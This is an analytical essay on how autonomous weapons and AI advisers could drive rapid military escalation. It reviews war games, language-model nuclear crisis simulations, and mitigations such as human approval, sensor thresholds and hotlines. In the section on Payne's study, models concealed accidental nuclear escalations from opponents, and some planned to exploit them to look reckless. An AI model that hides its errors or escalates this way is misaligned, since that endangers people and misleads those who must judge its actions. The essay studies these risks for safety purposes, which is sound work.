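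Machines might even be less likely than soldiers to fire too soon. A frightened soldier may shoot to save his own life, but a drone has no one aboard, so its programmers could make it hold fire until it had identified a threat with high confidence. Losing a drone also gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

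Weapons will show that restraint only if someone programs it, and commanders may not want to. A drone may have no fear of destruction, but the officers who sent the swarm may fear losing it before it can fire. Concern for human safety also shaped the Patriot's software, which classified the Tornado as a threat to the battery under rules that people had written to protect the crew. Altmann and Sauer also think that weapons without crews make leaders more willing to start a conflict. Such weapons risk no pilots and can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm that attacks from many directions is hard to stop. Each of these advantages makes striking first more attractive, which weakens crisis stability even if every sensor works correctly.

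### Secure nuclear forces and the pressure to automate

The most serious result of a fast exchange would be nuclear war. Horowitz explains why AI might or might not make nuclear war more likely, and relates this to second-strike forces, the weapons a country expects to survive an attack so that it can retaliate.

Using algorithms to detect nuclear attacks is one source of danger. Engineers would have to train them on simulated attacks because there is so little data from real ones, and an algorithm could fail on a case that the simulation left out. An enemy might also feed it false signals. If a government trusted the algorithm enough to remove the officers who watch the screens, or if those officers stopped questioning it, nobody would doubt a false alarm as Petrov did. However, an algorithm that recognized a launch sooner would give people more time to check it.

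AI might also make second-strike forces less secure. Drones could follow mobile launchers, and networks of sensors could detect submarines in narrow seas. A country that expected to lose its missiles would have a reason to fire them early. Horowitz doubts that the technology is close to this, partly because small sensors run short of power and communicate poorly through water. He grants that the risk would increase if progress were faster than most experts expect.

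Conventional fighting is a third route, the closest to the flash-war argument. A government that feared losing a war within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers have always planned for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster war need not change much. He makes an important exception for countries that run their nuclear and conventional forces through the same command network, because an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

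He predicts that countries confident of their ability to strike back will have little reason to take risks with automation, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and possibly Pakistan, will be more tempted. Authoritarian leaders may have another motive, because a machine won't refuse an order or join a coup. The prediction fits Schelling's point that safe retaliatory weapons remove the need to react quickly, and it suggests which countries to worry about most. But loop gain depends on both sides, so a confident country can still face a nervous one whose systems react strongly enough to keep the exchange going. Secure nuclear forces also don't directly stop two drone swarms from shooting at each other, although they give both governments more time to decide how to respond afterwards.

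Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new system more than its performance justifies. Experience may then make them trust it too little, before their confidence settles near the right level. An early accident could speed up that correction, but only if it is small enough to learn from. He acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability, so his prediction rests on theory and on what happened with other technologies.

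## What war games and simulated crises have measured

Researchers can't start a real crisis between two nuclear powers to see how their automated systems react, so they simulate one. In a war game, players act as commanders or governments and decide what to do in an invented conflict. The players used to be people, but in several recent studies they are language models. Most of these studies report how far the players escalated. For the flash-war argument, it would be more useful to know how strongly each side responded to the other's last move, because that determines the loop gain.

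### A lost drone and a lost crew

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, draws lessons from a war game involving AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show the other side how determined they were. This suggests that escalation could occur without a sensor error, because a commander who hands control to a machine as a warning has less time to withdraw the warning. RAND calls the study exploratory. A war game can show that a chain of events is plausible but not how often it would happen, and its imaginary machines behave as the people running it expect real ones to.

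Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Wargame of Drones*. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners during a dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile had just brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

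All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have recommended a strike regardless of what they lost, the chance that they would be the three whose crews died is 1 in 35.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still worried about looking weak, so they proposed protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Players who had lost a crew talked about recovering the bodies and punishing Katunia. These teams never mentioned the cost of the aircraft, although an MC-12 costs about four times as much as a Predator.

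Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers in a survey offering five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued. Two real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

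A weaker response to a loss lowers one of the two factors in the loop gain, but drones may raise the other. Leaders who expect no retaliation may be readier to shoot drones down, and Lin-Greenberg reports that another of his war games showed this. If replacing crews with drones halved one side's reaction to a shootdown but doubled the other side's readiness to shoot, the loop gain would not change. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate, so he thinks the restraint outweighs the greater readiness to shoot.

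The experiment did not test a feedback loop. All the players were on the American side, and Katunia never made another move, so each game contained only one response. Lin-Greenberg also expects countries to lose patience if losses mount, and sooner if they have few drones. Most importantly, people chose the response, with half an hour to discuss it, so the result may not apply to software that returns fire within a second.

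### Early games between language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times, using one model for all eight nations. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over a simulation, and the jumps followed no predictable pattern. A version of GPT-4 that its developers had not trained on human feedback performed worst. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that escalation was less common than peaceful action, and that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

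Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options available to players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they made different choices when details of the scenario changed. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Payne's nuclear crises

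*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three developers have released newer models since.

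On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 for his own calculations but showed the models only the descriptions.

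In 95 per cent of the games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The second figure may be too high, because it includes every choice from 450 upwards, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, in about 7 per cent of moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and wonders whether training has made concessions hard for models to choose. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore usually lost territory,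 and it never brought a direct benefit such as a treaty or a grateful ally.

### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew. Half of those twelve ended well before the deadline because one side had already won. The table shows each model's results against other models and the average number of the actions it chose.

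| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines hardly changed the average behaviour of Claude or Gemini, but they turned GPT-5.2 from the mildest player into one as aggressive as the others. In one game, a contest for mineral deposits, the side with more territory after the fifteenth and last turn would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

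Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one time frame may be dangerous under another. This is a sensible warning, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts of power. In one game with a deadline, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, the leader's regime faced destruction and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

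A nuclear strike on the last turn of a 15-turn game also cannot bring retaliation. Fear of retaliation is a large part of what restrains real governments, and the deadline removed it when a losing player most wanted to strike. Real crises have deadlines too, but the other side can still retaliate after they pass.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built in random accidents. When a model chose any nuclear-level action, including a mere announcement, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how risky the model had judged the situation to be. The game reported the accident to the affected model but showed its opponent only the more extreme action.

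GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one game, it chose a final nuclear warning (950), and an accident moved it up one step to 1,000. In the other, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as strictly limited to military targets. An accident moved it up three steps, past two kinds of threat, to an attack on the capital and population centres. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent first strike.

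Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the affected models to consider telling the other side, but none ever disclosed that an escalation was unintended. Some planned instead to exploit the accident by letting the opponent think they were reckless. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and as evidence of bad character.

This resembles the false alarms of the Cold War, but in 1979 and 1980 American officers could check a frightening display against independent sensors. Sensors would not have helped the opponent in Payne's game, because the escalation was real and only the intention behind it was in doubt. Admitting that the escalation was unintended might have helped, although the opponent would have had to decide whether to believe it.

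### How often threats met escalation

According to the abstract of Payne's study, threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The appendices record 285 conditional threats by models, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". On the next turn, the opponent de-escalated after 77 of them (27 per cent) and escalated or stayed at the same level after the other 208 (73 per cent).

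The 73 per cent combines opponents that stayed at the same level with those that escalated, so it is only an upper limit on counter-escalation, and the true share could be much lower. That share matters most because the loop may be amplifying when an opponent escalates, whereas a threat adds nothing to the exchange when the opponent stays at the same level. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the figure also mostly describes how opponents treated one model, which often failed to carry out its threats.

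Opponents de-escalated even less often after actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. An appendix counts 28 such turns that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them, or 14 per cent. The main text gives 18 per cent for the same threshold, but with so few cases the difference hardly matters. Neither figure is compared with the rate of de-escalation after turns without threats or attacks, so it is unclear whether nuclear use had any effect on that rate.

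The results do illustrate why testing a system against its own copy can be misleading. In the scenario about alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base and ended after 19 turns. The game between Claude and Gemini went further, to threats against cities, and ended after 16 turns. Each of these results comes from a single game.

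### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate prompts instead of the back-and-forth of a game, which allowed it to collect many more answers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

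In the escalation scenarios, models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

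These rates are per choice, while Payne's much higher rates are per game, and almost any player will have a high rate per game if it makes enough choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. The lowest rate in the benchmark was 8 per cent. If each choice in Payne's games had an independent 8 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 92 per cent of the games would still contain at least one nuclear choice.

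The benchmark's most useful result may be how unstable the answers were. Although only the order of the options changed between runs, all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the extra sentences raised the nuclear share for three models. One game between two such models is therefore weak evidence of how the next will go. Because each question stands alone, with no opponent to reply, the benchmark can't show whether an exchange would escalate or subside.

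### Can a simple instruction reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think alarm about these results is premature because American officials already use language models and can learn to use them more carefully. To test this, they repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected the model to escalate easily, which would make the test a hard one. They ran each version ten times and scored the nations' actions from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

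| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Think privately about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model's choice of words almost non-random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think privately about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the average by only 8 per cent. With the instruction to think about de-escalation, there were no nuclear actions in any of the ten runs, down from roughly six in ten runs before.

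The effect is large for such a small change. But if fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, a different 50 words from a nervous or aggressive staff might raise it just as easily. The improvement also shrank with time. On the last day, the two most effective changes lowered the score by about 40 per cent, less than over the whole game, and scores were still rising. With ten runs of each version, this could be noise. It is also what one would expect if the changes delayed escalation more than they prevented it, but a 14-day game is too short to tell.

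### What the games leave out

None of these models controls a weapon. Payne's players wrote about 1,200 words of reasoning per action, while the software on a drone may have a fraction of a second to classify a flash and shoot. That software need not contain a language model, and its mistakes would come from cameras and radars rather than from theories about an enemy's resolve. Language models are more likely to affect a war through advice. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but a model could still write the list of options those people receive.

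The menus also influence the results. A third of the options in Payne's game were at the nuclear level, so a player who chose at random would have picked one about a third of the time. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, two options out of five were nuclear, and every model chose them less often than a random player would. A real adviser could suggest calling the other side, waiting for better information, or something nobody had thought of. Lin-Greenberg warns that the low stakes of a game can make even professional players take more risks than they would in a real crisis, and nobody knows how far this applies to models.

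A more basic problem is that heavy escalation is not evidence of a high loop gain. If two players each escalate by one step every turn, whatever the other does, their game ends in nuclear war, but the gain is zero because neither reacts to the other. In Richardson's terms, they have grievances but no reactions. Researchers can't tell from a record of two sides escalating together whether grievances or reactions are driving them, and Claude's high average in Payne's games could come from either. The distinction matters because restraint by one side would calm only an opponent that reacts to it.

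### How to measure loop gain directly

An experiment could separate the two by changing the opponent's last move and nothing else. Lin-Greenberg's design already has this form, with a drone in one group and a crew in the other, but his outcome was a kind of response rather than an amount. To get a number, a tester would connect the system to a scripted opponent, bring it to the same situation many times, and choose at random whether the opponent makes a smaller or a larger move. The system's reaction factor is then

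(average reply to the larger move − average reply to the smaller move) / (larger move − smaller move)

Suppose system A fires an average of 2.5 shots when its opponent fires two, and 4.9 when its opponent fires four. It fires 2.4 more shots in response to two more from the opponent, so its factor is 2.4/2 = 1.2. If the same test gives system B a factor of 0.7, the product is 0.84, and an exchange between them should die out. A player that escalates regardless of what its opponent does would have the same average reply in both groups, so its factor would be zero.

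The test needs many runs, because when the factor is near 1, a small error changes the conclusion. If replies typically vary by two shots around their average, estimating A's factor with a standard error of about 0.05 takes some 800 runs with each move. That would be infeasible with teams of officers but is easy with software, which can restart from a saved state as often as needed.

One factor per system would not be enough, because a system can ignore one shot and overreact to ten. The tester would have to repeat the measurement with small and large moves. Bracken's argument that alerts remove checks is a reason to repeat it at every alert level too. The tester should also run the system at its real speed, with realistic sensor data that includes false signals.

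The tester could then connect A to B and check the prediction. The tester would run each trial twice from the same state, once undisturbed and once with A firing a single extra shot by mistake. If the product is 0.84, the difference between the two runs, averaged over many trials, should shrink by about 16 per cent a round. If it grows instead, the separate tests have missed something, such as a delay or a response that depends on several earlier moves.

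The accidents in Payne's games come close to this second test. They were random escalations that the opponent took to be deliberate, so a researcher could compare the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move after the same choice carried out without an accident. The comparison would have to match cases by the model's own estimate of risk, because that estimate set the chance of an accident. The 46 accident turns, spread over three models and seven scenarios, are probably too few for a precise answer, but Payne has put the full results online, and the same program could run thousands more games.

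A government without access to a rival's weapons could still test its own against scripted opponents with a wide range of reactions, and find out how strongly the rival would have to respond before an exchange escalated.

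## What can slow or break an escalating loop

A government that finds in such tests that its weapons react too strongly can program them to react less, without its rival's consent. A system with a factor of 0.5 makes an exchange die out against any rival whose factor is below 2. Software that only gives advice can also be made milder. A short instruction to think about de-escalation more than halved one language model's escalation score. The drawback of a factor of 0.5 is that a rival who fires ten shots gets only five back, and may decide that attacking is worthwhile.

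### Forgiving some provocations

Game theorists have studied this trade-off in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to enter programs in two tournaments of this game, and tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

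Tit-for-tat has a reaction factor of exactly 1, so the response to a mistake doesn't shrink from round to round. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns defecting until another mistake happens. That mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting in every round. However rare mistakes are, each player averages 2.25 points a round over a long game, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

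Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other side has defected. If it forgives a third of the time, an accidental defection leads on average to 1 + ⅔ + 4/9 + … = 3 defections, including the first, before cooperation resumes. With these points, a third is also the most it can safely forgive, because any more would let a player gain by cheating occasionally. A player who cheats once and then cooperates gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the other player punishes him in the next round, he gets nothing instead of 3. This happens two-thirds of the time, so the expected loss is also 2.

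In 1992 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population in which high-scoring strategies spread and players sometimes made mistakes. Defectors did well at first, then a strict strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced them, and finally a generous one took over. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reported in 1995 that generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, but that contrition worked even better against players who had. A contrite player who has defected by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating.

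Contrition works only when a player knows that it made the mistake. Software that mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket has not detected its error, so it will treat the other side's reply as unprovoked. Generosity is therefore more useful than contrition against misread signals.

Forgiveness is also riskier in a battle than in the game. A player who forgives a defection loses a few points, but a ship that ignores a missile may sink. A more practical form of generosity is to shoot down the missile and let a commander decide later whether to attack the launcher. But the launcher can fire again in the meantime, and an enemy could use up the ship's interceptors with cheap drones. Generosity also helps only if both sides expect the game to continue, so it offers little protection against an enemy who hopes to win with the first strike.

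### Thresholds and extra sensors

A system can also keep a false signal from starting an escalation by waiting for a second sensor to confirm it, but the system may then ignore a real attack if either sensor misses it. With three sensors, it can avoid much of this trade-off by acting when any two agree. The table assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm for one harmless signal in a thousand and misses 5 per cent of real attacks, and that the sensors' errors are unrelated.

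| Rule for reacting | False alarms per million harmless signals | Missed attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 50 |
| Either of two sensors | about 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 97.5 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 | 7 |

The last rule does better than a single sensor on both counts, but the extra sensors add weight and expense, and a small drone may have room for only one camera. The figures also no longer hold if the sensors share a weakness. Fog can blind several cameras at once, and an enemy who jams two of the three sensors can prevent the system from confirming any attack.

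A system can also wait to see whether a signal lasts. A glint may vanish within a fraction of a second, while a rocket motor burns for longer. If a missile is 20 kilometres away and flies a kilometre a second, an extra second of checking uses only a twentieth of the time before it arrives, but two drones 100 metres apart are too close to wait that long.

A threshold for the size of a provocation works similarly, because the system doesn't respond to anything smaller. An enemy who learns the threshold can stay just below it, taking a little more each time, which Schelling called salami tactics. Commanders can make this harder by keeping the threshold secret, but then the other side can't tell which of its actions will trigger a response. A threshold would not have filtered out NORAD's false alarm in 1979, when its screens showed 1,400 missiles.

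### Limits on what a weapon may do alone

If a false signal starts an exchange, a limit on automatic fire can keep it small. Suppose A's weapons may fire five shots before a person has to renew permission, while B's weapons fire two shots for each one they receive. B's automatic response then stops at ten shots, so A's limit restrains both sides even if B has no limit of its own. This works only if B reacts solely to A's shots. The limit also has to cover the whole force, since a hundred drones with five shots each could fire 500.

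Limits on how long and how widely a weapon can search reduce the chance that an exchange starts. A weapon that searches half the area for half the time encounters about a quarter as many objects that it could misread. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get input from its operator.

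An enemy can get around a time limit by waiting for it to expire, and around an area limit by staying outside the area. He can exhaust a limit on shots by sending cheap decoys before the real missile. Armed forces therefore have good reason to exempt missile interception from these limits, and it is also the task in which machines most need to act quickly. But the exemption is safe only if the software identifies targets correctly, which it failed to do when a Patriot shot down the British Tornado.

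### Distance and nuclear command

Moving forces apart weakens the coupling between them. A drone that flies 50 metres a second needs 200 seconds to cross ten kilometres, which is long enough for someone to check a second sensor and call a superior. Distance provides less time if the weapons react to radar. The main drawback of separation is that each side must leave ground or water empty. A country can't easily protect an ally or a disputed island from far away, and a rival that breaks the agreement and moves in first may be hard to remove.

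Governments can also try to keep a conventional exchange from reaching nuclear weapons. They could give nuclear forces their own satellites and communications, so that an attack on a conventional network does not look like the start of a nuclear war. But duplicate networks are expensive, and a rival might protect its conventional headquarters by placing them next to nuclear ones. Scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI in national security since 2019. In a joint 2020 article, the groups' leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, raised the idea of placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. Such proposals help officials prepare for talks but do not bind either government.

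The clearest official commitment is to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024. In December 2025, the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although the American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to maintain human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. So the disagreement was more about this resolution than about whether a machine should launch a nuclear weapon.

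Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not completely remove the coupling between the systems. If software combines the sensor data and ranks the threats, a false alarm can still reach the president, who will have only a few minutes to question it.

### What human approval adds

Requiring a person to approve each shot adds delay to the loop, and any refusals lower its gain. Suppose two systems each have a factor of 1.2, so the loop gain is 1.44. If an officer on one side refuses a third of the proposed shots, that side's factor falls to 0.8 and the loop gain to 0.96, so the exchange dies out. If he refuses only one in twenty, the loop gain is still about 1.37 and the exchange keeps escalating, slowed mainly by the added delay.

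The time an officer needs to approve each request also limits the rate of fire. At 20 seconds each, he can approve three a minute. If thirty arrive in a minute, he can leave most of them waiting, which in missile defence may mean letting missiles through, or he can approve them in batches. Batches are quick because he hardly examines the individual targets.

People may stop checking even when they have time. In an experiment on automation bias published in 1999, which Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time.

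The students in the laboratory were not trained officers, and no lives depended on their choices. A later study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests a short training course could make operators more confident without making them better at noticing errors.

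In another experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Airports insert false pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert. An air-defence unit could do something similar with false threats, but this would be risky, since the alarm of November 1979 began when test data reached the live screens. An officer also needs information to check the machine's conclusion against, because he has no basis for rejecting it if all he sees is "missile, 98 per cent".

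Governments often promise human involvement without promising that a person will approve each shot. The 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to switch on a weapon. The directive also requires senior review of most autonomous weapons, but it exempts some human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

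After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a commitment about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

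The word "major" leaves small exchanges of fire outside the agreement as Bessent described it, and a flash war could start with one. A drone that shoots at something it classifies as a rocket has not launched a major operation, and neither has a drone that shoots back, so both could comply with the agreement while the exchange grew.

### No shared authority to call a halt

Two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can stop both, as a stock exchange can halt all trading, so each can halt only its own weapons. If one side's weapons stop for five seconds, the other side can keep firing during that time without being fired on. Neither side can check that quickly whether the other has really stopped or is just reloading.

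Rival governments could agree in advance on a coded radio signal that makes both sides' weapons hold fire. But each would have to let a message from its enemy switch off its defences, and an attacker could fire first and send the signal right after. If both sides can see a halt coming, they might also fire early, as investors in China sold early in 2016 when they expected a trading halt. A temporary self-imposed limit is easier to arrange, and it gives governments time to talk.

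### Hotlines

A hotline can't stop an exchange that lasts a minute, but it can influence what governments do next. The most relevant agreements so far come from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

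Neither statement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. The analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in the other country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

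Bessent described the purpose similarly in November, when the Azerbaijani news agency Report quoted him as saying that the channel will let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That would suit a case in which a company's software escapes control, but it is less clear whether it would cover a misfiring drone. The Chinese text also says that the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which may matter more for encounters between weapons.

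A channel is useful only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Leaders may avoid a call because they don't yet know what happened or don't want to seem to accept the other side's behaviour. A government that opens the channel in quiet times and tests it regularly may at least avoid having to search for the right person in a crisis.

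The person who answers also has to decide whether to believe the caller. Someone who attacked deliberately has as much reason to call the strike an accident as someone who made a mistake. A caller who orders weapons to withdraw, or offers evidence, is easier to believe than one who only apologizes.

### Records for a later inquiry

A weapon can collect some of that evidence by recording what its sensors detected, how its software classified it and which person, if any, approved the shot. A rival would suspect that the owner had edited the recording. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to detect such edits. For each engagement, a computer calculates a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the complete record. Changing even one character would produce a different code. The owner hands over only the code at the time, which reveals nothing about the weapon.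 If an inquiry later needs the record, inspectors can recalculate the code to check that nobody has altered the record.

This proves that the record hasn't changed since the owner handed over the code, but not that it was accurate to begin with. A state could program its weapons to log a human approval that never happened, and inspectors would need other evidence, such as radar data from a third country, to detect that. The owner may also refuse to release a record that shows how its sensors work.

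Records can reduce the response to a first exchange and let engineers find the fault before it happens again, but they can't slow the exchange itself because nobody reads them in time. Ukrainian investigators got similar information by luck in Zaporizhzhia, where the computers in the Russian drones were not encrypted. A planned system of records would let the weapon's owner show that a shot was a mistake without waiting for an enemy to recover the wreckage.

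### Rules for encounters between machines

Armed forces can also agree beforehand on how their machines should behave when they meet. The model for this is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and close passes between their ships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also set up signals for announcing manoeuvres, and the two navies met every year to review complaints.

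The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged in 1985 that the agreement had reduced serious incidents. Relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s, so the rules were not the only cause. The crisis of October 1973 severely tested the rules after only 17 months. Ships from both fleets still followed each other at close range, but they did not fire.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model in 2021. It might require uncrewed ships and aircraft to keep a minimum distance, give way in certain situations and avoid pointing weapons or targeting radars at the other side. Such rules lower the gain by removing actions that the other side's software could mistake for an attack. They also avoid the hardest problem in arms control for software, which is inspecting the code, because a violation such as a drone coming within 50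 metres of a ship can be observed from outside.

A machine may keep to a minimum distance more reliably than a captain who wants to show off. But a rival who knows that the machine will always give way can push it out of an area without firing. A programmer could have a drone give way only three times before calling its operator, which would make the rule harder to exploit but less predictable. The agreement would also do little during a war, when both sides are trying to hit each other, so it would mainly be useful in peacetime and at the start of a crisis.

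### Verifying a ban

A treaty could ban some autonomous weapons. Arms-control specialists mainly object that inspectors can't easily tell whether a country is complying. A drone that waits for a human command and one that chooses its own targets may have the same camera, computer and explosive. An engineer could remove the need for a human command with a software update after the inspectors leave.

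Supporters of a ban reply that treaties can work without complete verification. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have not adopted such lasers as ordinary weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Blinding lasers promised little that other weapons couldn't do, so armies lost little by giving them up. A drone that acts without an operator reacts faster and is harder to jam, which makes cheating on a ban more tempting.

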